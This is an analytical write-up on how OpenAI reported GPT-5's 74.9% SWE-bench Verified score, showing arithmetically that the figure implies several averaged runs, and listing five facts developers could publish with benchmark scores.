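> In its announcement of GPT-5 for developers, dated 7 August 2025, OpenAI reports a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, having omitted 23 of the 500 tasks and kept 477. One attempt per task, graded right or wrong, cannot produce that score: 357 successes give 74.84% and 358 give 75.05%, and neither becomes 74.9% when rounded or truncated to one decimal place. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI averaged several runs. Two runs are enough (715 successes in 954 attempts, or 74.948%), and any larger number would also fit. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reports averaging four attempts per task on the same 477 tasks, but with a different setting for the length of the model's output, and it does not say how many attempts produced the 74.9%. A typing error is possible but unlikely, because the same figure appears in the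 announcement's text, its table and the system card. Repeated runs on all 500 tasks would also fit, so the score does not independently confirm the count of 477. This finding concerns a missing run count and is not evidence that the score is too high or that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone. The question for OpenAI is how many attempts per task the 74.9% averages, and how many of all the attempts succeeded.

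If OpenAI answered, the write-up should include the answer and say whether it fits. If OpenAI didn't answer, the write-up should say when the question was sent and leave the conclusion unchanged, because the lack of a reply doesn't make any of the explanations more precise.

### Five facts that would replace the inference

Readers would not need to infer anything if developers published five facts with each score:

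- how many tasks they scored;
- which tasks they omitted, and why;
- how many times each model attempted each task;
- how they combined the attempts, for example by averaging them all or by choosing one answer per task;
- how many attempts or tasks counted as successes.

OpenAI discloses much more about the omitted tasks than about the runs. Its GPT-5 announcement lists all 23 of them, including seven from Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, and four from Sphinx, a tool for producing documentation. Other researchers can try to run all 23 to check whether they cause technical problems.

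The announcement gives no run count for any of the 29 rows in its table. A reader can't assume that the four attempts in the system card apply to the other benchmarks, because OpenAI states in the same card that it made only one attempt per problem on SWE-Lancer. Adding a run count to each row would have taken less space than the names of the 23 omitted tasks.
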